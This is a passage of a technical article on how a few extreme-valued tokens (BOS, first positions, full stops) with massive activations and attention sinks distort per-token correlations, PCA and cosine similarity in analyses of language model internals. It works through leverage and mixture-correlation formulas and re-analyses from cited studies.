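# How special tokens with extreme values distort correlations in per-token analyses of language model internals

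## Per-token measurements and the tokens with extreme values

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a marker that isn't text. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. To learn what these numbers represent, researchers often start with a per-token analysis. They run text through the model, record one number for each token, and correlate those numbers with some property of the text at each point. For example, if activations tend to be larger on unpredictable words, researchers may conclude that the activations track how surprising a word is.

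The procedure treats all the tokens as one sample, but in most models a few tokens, usually at the very start of the text or at a full stop, have internal values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers can determine a correlation by themselves. They also tend to be linguistically unusual.

### From a sentence to a correlation

Several papers on this subject use "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." as a test input. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into six words and two full stops. Many tokenizers also add special tokens, which are markers that are not part of the text, such as a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front, an end token, separators, or padding that brings short inputs up to a common length. Some writers call any such marker a sentinel. In T5, a Google model from 2019, a sentinel is specifically a numbered placeholder for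 a stretch of text that training removes and the model has to restore.

With a BOS token in front, the example has nine tokens. The model keeps one vector for each, the residual stream, and updates it at every layer. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token separately. The analyst picks a layer and computes one number for each token. This is usually the norm (length) of the token's vector, but sometimes the vector's projection onto a direction of interest or the amount of attention the token receives from other tokens. The analyst then pairs this number with the token's frequency, position, part of speech or surprisal.

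A token's surprisal is the negative log probability the model gave it, −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), and is high when the token was unexpected. The model computes that probability at position i − 1, so either the surprisal of xᵢ or that of the next token, xᵢ₊₁, could reasonably go with position i.

| Position | Token | Surprisal of the token standing here | Surprisal of the next token, predicted from here |
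|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | none | "Summer", given only the BOS |
| 1 | Summer | "Summer", given only the BOS | "is", given "Summer" |
| 2 | is | "is", given "Summer" | "warm", given "Summer is" |
| 4 | first full stop | full stop, given "Summer is warm" | "Winter", given the first sentence |
| 8 | last full stop | full stop, given all that precedes it | none |

Either pairing can be right, depending on the question. The first tests whether the internal state reflects surprise at the token just read, and the second tests whether it reflects how hard the next token is to predict. They differ most at the start of the text, where the BOS vector has no surprisal under the first pairing and takes the surprisal of "Summer" under the second. Shifting one list by one place in the code swaps the pairings.

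### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named and loosely defined these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A coordinate of the residual stream is a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. The largest value they recorded in Llama 2 7B was 2,622, where the median was 0.2. The largest in Mixtral 8x7B was 7,100, and values in Llama 2 70B passed 15,000. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at one layer are massive, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533.

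A vector of 4,096 coordinates, typically 0.2 to 0.3 in magnitude, has a norm of roughly 13 to 19. If one coordinate is 2,600, the norm is at least 2,600, whatever the values of the other 4,095.

The values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which is why Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as fixed biases, constants that the model stores at certain tokens. This is a problem for per-token analysis because the largest values in the sample carry the least information about the words.

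Unlike a massive activation, an outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large at many tokens, so it doesn't single out any particular token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them were coordinates where the massive activations occurred.

The effect of massive activations on a per-token analysis depends on the layer. In Llama 2 7B they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then fade, so they would show up in an analysis of layer 15 but not of layer 1. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that the values climb gradually from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3, and suspect that the extra normalisation steps in those models are the cause. In Gemma 3 the values can exceed 65,536, about the largest number that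 the common 16-bit format can hold.

### How early layers write them

The residual stream is a running sum, so a value that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, the middle blocks contribute amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, and a few late blocks cancel them. The block that adds them is a feed-forward block. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) locates it in layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it in layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

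A feed-forward block of the kind these models use multiplies two projections of its input by each other, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, Sun, Canziani and colleagues approximate the output as

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the token's vector after normalisation, λ_k is an unusually large constant, and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share. A token whose vector lines up with s sets off all of them at once. Other tokens set off none.

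The first token aligns with s mostly because of its position. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and attention there reduces to the same linear map for every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item at position 0 in turn, 98.4% to 99.9% of the items produced massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so at other positions.

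Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple geometrical reason why the first position stands out. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, and an average of vectors that point different ways is shorter than the vectors themselves. If each has length 1 and any two have an expected inner product of α², the expected squared length of the average is

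α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ²

where the pᵢ are the attention weights. The first token has a single weight, equal to 1, so its output has the greatest possible length. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS, the measured norm after the first attention block fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64. That is a modest difference, but it is there in every text, and the feed-forward blocks can amplify it. Full stops and newlines seem to arrive by a similar route: Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, which puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token.

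### Attention sinks, and what they may be for

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, and reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block).

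Which tokens serve as the attention sink matters little. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites figures from Xiao and colleagues for Llama 2 13B. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.40 with the first four tokens in place, 5,158 without them, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced them.

Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an overlap of about 95%. Normalisation connects the two. Before each attention block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. If a vector has two very large coordinates, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero. The result is nearly the same vector in every text, and attention heads can learn to attend to it.

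It is less clear why models learn this. Part of the reason is that the softmax function forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head must assign its full weight even when no token is useful. An and colleagues found that the vectors heads copy from sink tokens are short, so attending to a sink adds little to the residual stream and works roughly as an off switch. Barbero and colleagues argue that this switch limits over-mixing, in which attention repeatedly averages tokens together and makes their vectors alike. When they changed a single word in a text given to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the BOS token was missing. As their account predicts, the share of strong sink heads also rises with size in the Llama 3.1 family, from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model.

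Attention sinks can exist without the huge values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch with different normalisation, and one variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 while keeping the sinks and about the same perplexity (10.1 before, 10.0 after). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) collects more cases in which one occurs without the other. In one published experiment, a gate inside the attention block cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. An analyst therefore has to check the norms as well as the attention.

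### Which tokens are extreme in which models

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by which tokens have massive activations. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first position has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline has them too. In the third group, which includes Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, other delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", also have them. By default, the researchers ran the models without a BOS token, and later work shows that this changes which tokens have massive activations in some model families.

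Whether a model has massive activations can depend on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, most clearly in Gemma. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 9B without a BOS token, but found them in all three after adding one. Gemma 3 has them either way, though they are much larger with the BOS token, and in the 4B and 12B versions they also appear on ordinary content words such as "cold" and "polished". Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo 2 7B.

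The sources disagree about Mistral. When the BOS was absent, Oh and colleagues found extreme values in Mistral 7B only at the first full stop, not at the first position. When they put a BOS in front, the full stop lost its extreme values. They show this on one short example, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 long sequences. But Peng and colleagues found a matching pattern in attention, using a larger sample and a later version of the model. When they removed the BOS, the share of heads that treat the first position as a sink, averaged over layers, fell from 87% to 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 94% to 89%, and only in the first two layers.

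Training history probably explains much of this. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token. When a model was trained with BOS always in first place, removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05%. A model trained without BOS formed a sink at whatever token came first. Peng and colleagues point instead to Mistral's sliding attention window, which moves past the first token in long texts. This is plausible, but they infer it from the architecture and do not test it.

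A BOS token and the first position can also both be sinks in the same input. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes a test on three models in which the BOS token swapped places with the token at position 16. The BOS token was still a sink in its new position, and the first position also remained one, with strength that varied by model. A BOS token later in the input doesn't always have massive activations, however. In Llama 2, Oh and colleagues found none on a BOS token inserted after the first full stop.

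Qwen models do not use a BOS token, but their first token still has extreme values, and other tokens may too. Massive activations typically concentrate variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along one direction in a middle layer. Leaving out the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it remained at 99.7%.

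| Model | Where massive activations appear | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama 2 13B | first position | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | first position, first full stop or newline | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | first position; a BOS wherever it stands | Oh and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | a BOS wherever it stands; without one, the first full stop (disputed) | Oh and colleagues |
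| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | BOS only | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | with or without a BOS; also some content words | Owen and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | first position, with signs of others | Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Delisle and Tan |
| OLMo 2 7B | none found | Owen and colleagues |

Many recent hybrid models alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less computation and carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, along with smaller test models. The extreme values peak just before each full-attention layer, and they fall less between peaks when the full-attention layers are closer together. In one 1.3B test model, the intervening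 layers kept on average 18% of the peak value with full attention in every twelfth layer, and 78% with full attention in every third layer. The token with the largest value also changes more often from one layer to the next than in an ordinary transformer, so a list of extreme tokens drawn up at one layer of a hybrid model may be wrong a few layers later.

### The same tokens are odd as language

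A BOS token has no surprisal, because there is no earlier token to predict it from. The analyst has to drop it or assign it a conventional value, such as zero. The first real word has a surprisal only if a BOS precedes it. That surprisal is usually high, because the model can only draw on how often texts begin with that word.

It is also hard to assign a frequency to a BOS token. Word-frequency lists don't include it, so an analyst who looks it up and adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero places it at the bottom of the scale. Counting tokens in the model's input instead gives one BOS per document, which can put it well above most words. It also has no part of speech, and its position is by definition the lowest in the sample. Full stops, "and" and "of" are real text, but they rank at the top of any frequency list, so in a model where they carry massive activations, some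 of the most frequent tokens have the largest norms.

In the example sentence, Llama 2 7B has its extreme values at the BOS and the first full stop. If the analyst pairs each token's norm with that token's own surprisal, the BOS either drops out, because it has no surprisal, or enters with whatever value the software filled in. If the analyst uses the next token's surprisal instead, the BOS's norm, which is in the thousands, is paired with the surprisal of "Summer". If the tokenizer adds no BOS, "Summer" has the extreme norm.

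## How a few extreme tokens change a correlation

An analyst who pairs the norm of the BOS token with the surprisal of "Summer" adds a point to the scatter plot that lies far to the right of all the others. Statisticians call the power of such a point to move a fitted line or a correlation its leverage. For a straight line fitted to n points, the leverage of point i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)²

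where x̄ is the mean of x. Leverage depends only on x. It averages 2/n and cannot exceed 1, and the line passes almost exactly through any point whose leverage is close to 1, whatever that point's y.

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and one of them has a norm 100 standard deviations above the average of the other 127. Its leverage is 0.987, which is 63 times the average leverage. Including this token in the fit reduces the line's error at that token to 1.3% of what it would be if the line were fitted to the other 127 alone.

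A more extreme textbook example, from 1973, has eleven points, ten with x = 8 and one with x = 19. The Pearson correlation is 0.816, but without the point at x = 19, x doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), which deals with language-model perplexities, has a less extreme example. It pairs the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 with a list whose last entry, k, can grow. With the list 1, 2, 3, 4, k, the correlation is 1.00 at k = 5, 0.89 at k = 10, 0.80 at k = 20 and 0.72 at k = 100. Beyond that it hardly changes, because it approaches a limit of 0.71, which is the same however the first four values in each list are paired.

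### A formula for the pooled correlation

The same thing happens in a per-token analysis, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share p of the tokens is special and the rest are ordinary. Let x and y be two per-token quantities, such as norm and surprisal, standardized using the means and standard deviations of the ordinary tokens. Among the ordinary tokens, x and y then each have variance 1, so their covariance equals their correlation, r₀. Suppose also that every special token has x = a, and that the special tokens' y values have mean b and standard deviation 1, like the ordinary tokens' spread.

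Treating x as constant among special tokens is a mild simplification. In Llama 2 7B, the spread of the extreme values would add only about 0.3% to the variance that these tokens contribute.

The covariance of the pooled data is the average covariance inside the two groups plus the covariance of the group means. Inside the ordinary group it is r₀, and inside the special group it is zero, because x is constant there. The pooled mean lies a fraction p of the way from the ordinary mean to the special mean, so the gap between the groups contributes p(1 − p)²ab + (1 − p)p²ab, which simplifies to p(1 − p)ab. The variances work the same way:

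cov(x, y) = (1 − p)r₀ + p(1 − p)ab

var(x) = (1 − p) + p(1 − p)a²

var(y) = 1 + p(1 − p)b²

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the Pearson correlation of all the tokens together:

r = [(1 − p)r₀ + p(1 − p)ab] / √{[(1 − p) + p(1 − p)a²][1 + p(1 − p)b²]}

Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, review the general version of this split, for data that fall into any number of groups. Applied here, it gives a form that is easier to read. Let w be the share of the variance of x that comes from the gap between special and ordinary tokens, and v the same share for y. Then, when a and b have the same sign,

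r ≈ r₀ √[(1 − w)(1 − v)] + √(wv)

The approximation leaves out a factor of √(1 − p) that multiplies r₀. This factor is 0.996 in the examples below. The last term is negative if a and b have opposite signs. It has no correlation coefficient of its own because there are only two group means, and two points always lie on a straight line. Any difference in y between special and ordinary tokens, whatever its cause, therefore enters the result as a perfect correlation with weight √(wv).

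### Inflation, masking and reversal

In this example, one token in every 128 is special, so p = 1/128, and a = 100. This value of a is moderate, since a norm of 2,600 in Llama 2 7B would put a at about 500 if ordinary norms had a standard deviation of 5.

Suppose first that norm and surprisal are unrelated among ordinary tokens (r₀ = 0), but the special tokens have surprisals three standard deviations above average (b = 3), as they might when the analyst pairs each BOS with the surprisal of the first word. The pooled correlation is

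r = 2.33 / √(78.5 × 1.07) ≈ 0.25

The gap accounts for 98.7% of the variance of x and 6.5% of the variance of y, and √(0.987 × 0.065) is again about 0.25. An analyst could easily report this correlation as a modest link between activation size and surprisal, although there is no link among 127 of every 128 tokens.

The opposite error doesn't even require unusual surprisals. If r₀ = 0.5 and b = 0, then

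r = 0.496 / √78.5 ≈ 0.06

Among ordinary tokens, the norm accounts for a quarter of the variance in surprisal, but the correlation across all tokens, including the special ones, is close to zero. The special tokens here increase the standard deviation of the norm, which the correlation formula divides by, without adding to the covariance.

When both effects occur together, the sign of the correlation can change. With b = 3, a true correlation of −0.5 among the ordinary tokens gives a pooled correlation of +0.20, and a true correlation of +0.5 gives +0.31. The pooled correlation differs by only 0.11 between these cases, although the true correlation differs by 1.0.

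The effects of different extreme tokens can also offset each other. Let y be word frequency, with r₀ = 0, and suppose the BOS token is missing from the frequency list and ends up at b = −3. On its own, this token produces a correlation of −0.25. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop is extreme too. If it has the same a but b = +2, because full stops are frequent, the correlation shrinks to −0.06. The artefact's size and sign can therefore differ between models because different tokens have the extreme values.

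### Why a hardly matters beyond a certain size

With r₀ = 0, p = 1/128 and b = 3, the pooled correlation is 0.17 at a = 10, 0.24 at a = 30, 0.254 at a = 100 and 0.255 at a = 1,000. As a grows, r approaches

b√[p(1 − p)] / √[1 + p(1 − p)b²]

which doesn't contain a at all. The turning point is a = 1/√p, or about 11 here, where half of the variance of x comes from the special tokens. Well beyond it, x is in effect a yes-or-no variable that marks whether a token is special, and the correlation reflects only how y differs between the two groups.

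The correlation is therefore nearly the same whether a model's largest activation is 2,600 or 15,000. Halving the extreme values wouldn't help much, since going from a = 100 to a = 50 lowers the correlation only from 0.254 to 0.249. Masking does keep increasing with a, because the surviving part of r₀ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/a, but most of it is already gone by a = 100.

The share of special tokens and their typical y affect the correlation. The table's middle columns give the limiting correlation when r₀ = 0, and the last column gives the fraction of a true correlation that remains when a = 100 and b = 0.

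| Tokens per special token | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 | Fraction of r₀ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 6% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 30% |

Longer texts reduce the artefact, at least in models where only the first position is extreme, but the correlation falls more slowly than the share of special tokens. Cutting that share by a factor of eight cuts the correlation by a bit less than a factor of three. Two analysts using the same model and corpus can therefore get different correlations if one feeds the model individual sentences and the other feeds it long passages.

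### More sequences do not help

Adding more texts of the same length doesn't change p, because each sequence adds its own special token. Collecting more data, the usual remedy for an outlier, therefore doesn't reduce the distortion.

With more data, the estimate becomes more precise, but around the wrong value. *A mixture distribution approach for assessing genetic impact from twin study* (2025) notes that Pearson's coefficient converges to the correlation of the mixture, which generally differs from the correlation within a component. In its simulations, the coefficient averaged about 0.30 when the components had equal means. With unequal means, it averaged 0.045 in one setting and 0.040 in another, so it was no closer to 0.30 in the second setting even though the standard deviation was about half as large (0.047, compared with 0.093).

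Significance tests make this worse, because a tiny p-value rules out chance but not distortion by extreme tokens. With r = 0.25, a single sequence of 128 tokens gives a p-value of about 0.004, and a hundred such sequences give one below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ if the analyst treats the tokens as independent. If extreme tokens reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.06, the result would still be highly significant in that larger sample, so a paper could describe it as a weak but very reliable effect.

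Multiple outliers don't reliably cancel each other out. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) started from 200 points with a Pearson correlation of 0.231, added an outlier at x = 5, y = 5, and then tried a second outlier at positions all over the plot. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.186 to 0.377, and 77% of them differed from the original by more than 0.05. Special tokens are less likely to cancel than these scattered outliers, because they all have nearly the same x and usually differ from ordinary tokens in the same direction in y.

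Pooling sequences also makes special tokens harder to detect by deleting one token at a time and recomputing the correlation. In a single sequence, deleting the BOS changes the correlation drastically. In a pool of 1,000 sequences, each BOS has a leverage of only about 0.001, and deleting one changes almost nothing because the others remain. Its leverage is still 63 times the average, so an analyst can find the special tokens by comparing leverages.

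### The same tokens after ranking

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it makes no difference whether the largest norm is 20 or 20,000. Tu and colleagues define the population version for continuous variables as

12 cov{F(x), F(y)}

where F(x) is the fraction of tokens with a value no larger than x. These fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and the 12 cancels it.

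Suppose again that x and y are unrelated among ordinary tokens, and that the special tokens rank at the top of both lists. They fill the highest p of each scale, so their average rank is 1 − p/2. The ordinary tokens fill the rest and average (1 − p)/2. The gap is exactly 1/2 on both scales, however extreme the raw values were. The covariance between the groups is therefore p(1 − p)/4, and the Spearman correlation is

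12 × p(1 − p)/4 = 3p(1 − p)

With p = 1/128, this comes to 0.02, compared with 0.25 for Pearson. The special tokens tie with one another in x, but these ties change the result by less than one part in a million. Masking also nearly disappears. If b = 0, a true rank correlation of 0.5 falls only to 0.49.

Statisticians describe this contrast using influence functions, which give the rate at which an estimate starts to change when a small share of the data moves to a chosen point. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), a paper on financial data, notes that the influence function is unbounded for Pearson and bounded for Spearman. In the inflation example, the initial rate is ab = 300 for Pearson and at most 3 for Spearman. This rate is a good approximation only while pa² is small. Multiplying 300 by 1/128 would give an impossible correlation of 2.3, so extreme values this large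 require the full formula.

Even a rank correlation of 0.02 would be highly significant with 1,000 sequences. The artefact is larger when special tokens are more common. The rank correlation is 0.09 when one token in 32 is special, and 0.27 when one in ten is, as in a corpus of very short sentences.

### From one number to the whole vector

Many analyses use the whole vector at each token instead of a single number. They might look for the direction in which the vectors vary most, or count how many directions the vectors occupy. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one extreme token is enough to control these measures too.

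Stack the token vectors x₀, x₁, … as the rows of a matrix X. Its largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest total that any single direction can capture when one squares each token's projection onto that direction and adds them up. Let M be the squared norm of the extreme token x₀, let R be the sum of the squared norms of all the others, and let θᵢ be the angle between x₀ and xᵢ. Define the alignment of the other tokens with x₀ as

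α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

with the sum running over every token except x₀. Alignment lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections of the tokens onto any single direction, so it is at least as large as the sum for the direction of x₀. In that direction, x₀ contributes its full squared norm, M, and every other token contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ. The other tokens' contributions add up to αR, which proves that σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

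Several bounds follow. The squared norms of all the tokens add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the share of this total that lies along the leading direction, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the anisotropy, is at least

s = (c + α)/(c + 1)

and σ₁² is at least (c + α)/(1 − α) times the sum of all the other squared singular values. Researchers also use an entropy, H, which is high when many directions share the total evenly and zero when one direction has everything. If X has k nonzero singular values and s is at least 1/k, then

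H ≤ −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s) log(k − 1)

The last part covers the maximum-entropy case, in which the remaining 1 − s spreads evenly over the other k − 1 directions. As c grows, s approaches 1 and the bound falls to zero.

For 127 ordinary tokens with a norm of 16 and one token with a norm of 2,600, roughly the figures for Llama 2 7B, M is 6.76 million, R is about 32,500 and c is 208. Even with α = 0, at least 99.5% of the total lies along one direction, and the entropy is below 0.08 bits, out of a possible 7. With 4,095 ordinary tokens instead of 127, the share is still at least 86%.

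In Pythia 410M, a small open model, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the measured values nearly equal these bounds in the middle layers, where the extreme token is present, but that the bounds are loose in the early layers. They also found that αR is small compared with M, so the norm of the one token accounts for nearly all of the effect. If several tokens are extreme, the total can spread over as many directions as there are extreme tokens, which is still only a few.

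Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as the model compressing its representations into a few directions in the middle layers. This describes the matrix as a whole, but the numerical example holds even if the 127 ordinary vectors are all at right angles to one another, as spread out as they can be. Low entropy for the whole matrix is therefore not evidence that the ordinary tokens have become more alike.

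The theorem concerns the raw vectors, whereas principal component analysis first subtracts their mean. This makes little difference when the extreme token is rare. If the mean special vector and the mean ordinary vector are a distance D apart, the variance along the line between them is at least p(1 − p)D², by the same reasoning as in the mixture formula. In the example, this is again more than 99% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan, who subtract the mean, found that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. Where one extreme token per text causes this, a token's position along PC1 mostly indicates whether it is that token. Correlating PC1 with surprisal is then the limiting case of the mixture formula, in which x is a yes-or-no variable.

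### Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

A few coordinates can distort a comparison even if no token stands out. Researchers often compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that it is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

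Averaging each coordinate's term in the cosine over many random pairs of tokens gives that coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. In a made-up example, one coordinate equals 100 for every token, and the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine of about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, and almost all of it comes from the first coordinate.

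Timkey and van Schijndel ran text from Wikipedia through four models with 768 coordinates each and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. They did the same for two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word the same vector in every context.

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% |
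| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| GloVe | none | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Word2Vec | none | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% |

They call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one of them averages 180.0, while the other coordinates average −0.084.

Cosines can still distinguish between pairs of tokens when their average is high. A large but constant coordinate would push every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates could still determine which pairs are more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, r² was 0.046 after they removed one coordinate. In the last layer of GPT-2, it was 0.82 after they removed one and 0.23 after they removed three. So in these layers a few coordinates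 also determine which tokens look similar.

A coordinate can dominate the cosine but have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the rogue dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, one at a time, had very little effect on the models' predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined when other similarity measures outperform cosine. The study compared 19 measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, and scored each measure by how well it agreed with human labels on seven datasets. One measure ranks the coordinates within each vector and correlates the ranks, so a very large coordinate counts only as the highest rank. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, cosine scored 0.324 and this measure scored 0.053 higher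 on average. In the other ten models, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001.

Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance. In the nine affected models, the average cosine score rose to 0.417 and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause cosine's poor performance in these models, although removing them also removes any useful information they carry. In the ten unaffected models, removing the dominant directions made cosine slightly worse.

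The study also contains a small example of leverage. Across the 19 models, the share of variance in the top coordinate predicts the gain over cosine with a Pearson correlation of 0.95, but GPT-2 lies far from the rest, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. The other models also follow the relationship. Parupudi reports that the correlation is 0.91 without GPT-2, and 0.86 when computed on ranks.

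### Extreme tokens and outlier dimensions

An extreme token is an unusual row of the matrix X and an outlier dimension is an unusual column, so they need different remedies. Dropping the first position removes an extreme token but not an outlier dimension. Subtracting the mean vector removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but has almost no effect on a rare extreme token, as the PC1 calculation showed.

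Extreme tokens and outlier dimensions often occur together in real data. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Averaging over tokens can also make an extreme token look like an outlier dimension. Parupudi's sentence vectors for GPT-2, for example, are averages over the tokens of a sentence. If the average includes an extreme first token, then every sentence vector includes that token's large coordinates divided by the number of tokens, and the value of the apparent outlier dimension would depend mainly on sentence length.

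Simple correlations are a poor way to distinguish a direction that is extreme on every token from one that is extreme only at the first. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes a few coordinates as huge and nearly constant on every token. As evidence, it reports that the directions of greatest variance have correlations below 0.08 in absolute value with both position and token frequency. But a direction that is extreme only at the first position would pass the same test. In sequences of 512 tokens, its Pearson correlation with position would be at most about 0.076 in absolute value, because position runs evenly from 0 to 511 and the direction separates only position 0 from the rest. Its rank correlation would be below 0.01. Plotting the values at position 0 separately would be a much better test.

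### Working back from a published correlation

A published paper usually reports only the pooled correlation, which many combinations of r₀, p, a and b can produce. With p = 1/128 and a = 100, a pooled correlation of 0.25 could come from r₀ = 0.5 and b = 2.3, from r₀ = 0 and b = 3, or from r₀ = −0.5 and b = 3.7. These values of b differ only modestly, so a reader who doesn't know the surprisal of first words precisely can't tell whether the relationship among ordinary tokens is positive, absent or negative.

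The correlation may also be sound. The analyst may have dropped the first position, or the software may have done so by default. The measurement may come from a layer before the extreme values appear, or from a model such as OLMo 2 7B, in which researchers found none. Theory gives the possible size of the distortion, but a reader needs the per-token values to tell whether a particular published correlation is distorted.

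## Re-analyses of the same data with and without special tokens

The most direct way to test whether a few extreme tokens produce a result is to recompute it without them, keeping the model, text and code the same. Few studies report both versions. Delisle and Tan report the largest set of such comparisons. Their paper is about sparse autoencoders but also includes exclusion tests, regressions on surprisal and a correlation with word frequency.

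### PC1 with and without the first position

Delisle and Tan studied ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran each paragraph or heading through the model separately, truncated to 128 tokens. They recorded the residual stream after the middle block, leaving out padding but keeping any special tokens the tokenizer adds by default.

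The exclusion test used about 10,000 tokens from 128 sequences in each of six models. It measured the share of variance along PC1 with all tokens included, then refitted PC1 without the first position, and finally dropped all special tokens too. First positions make up only 1.3% of the sample.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
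| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
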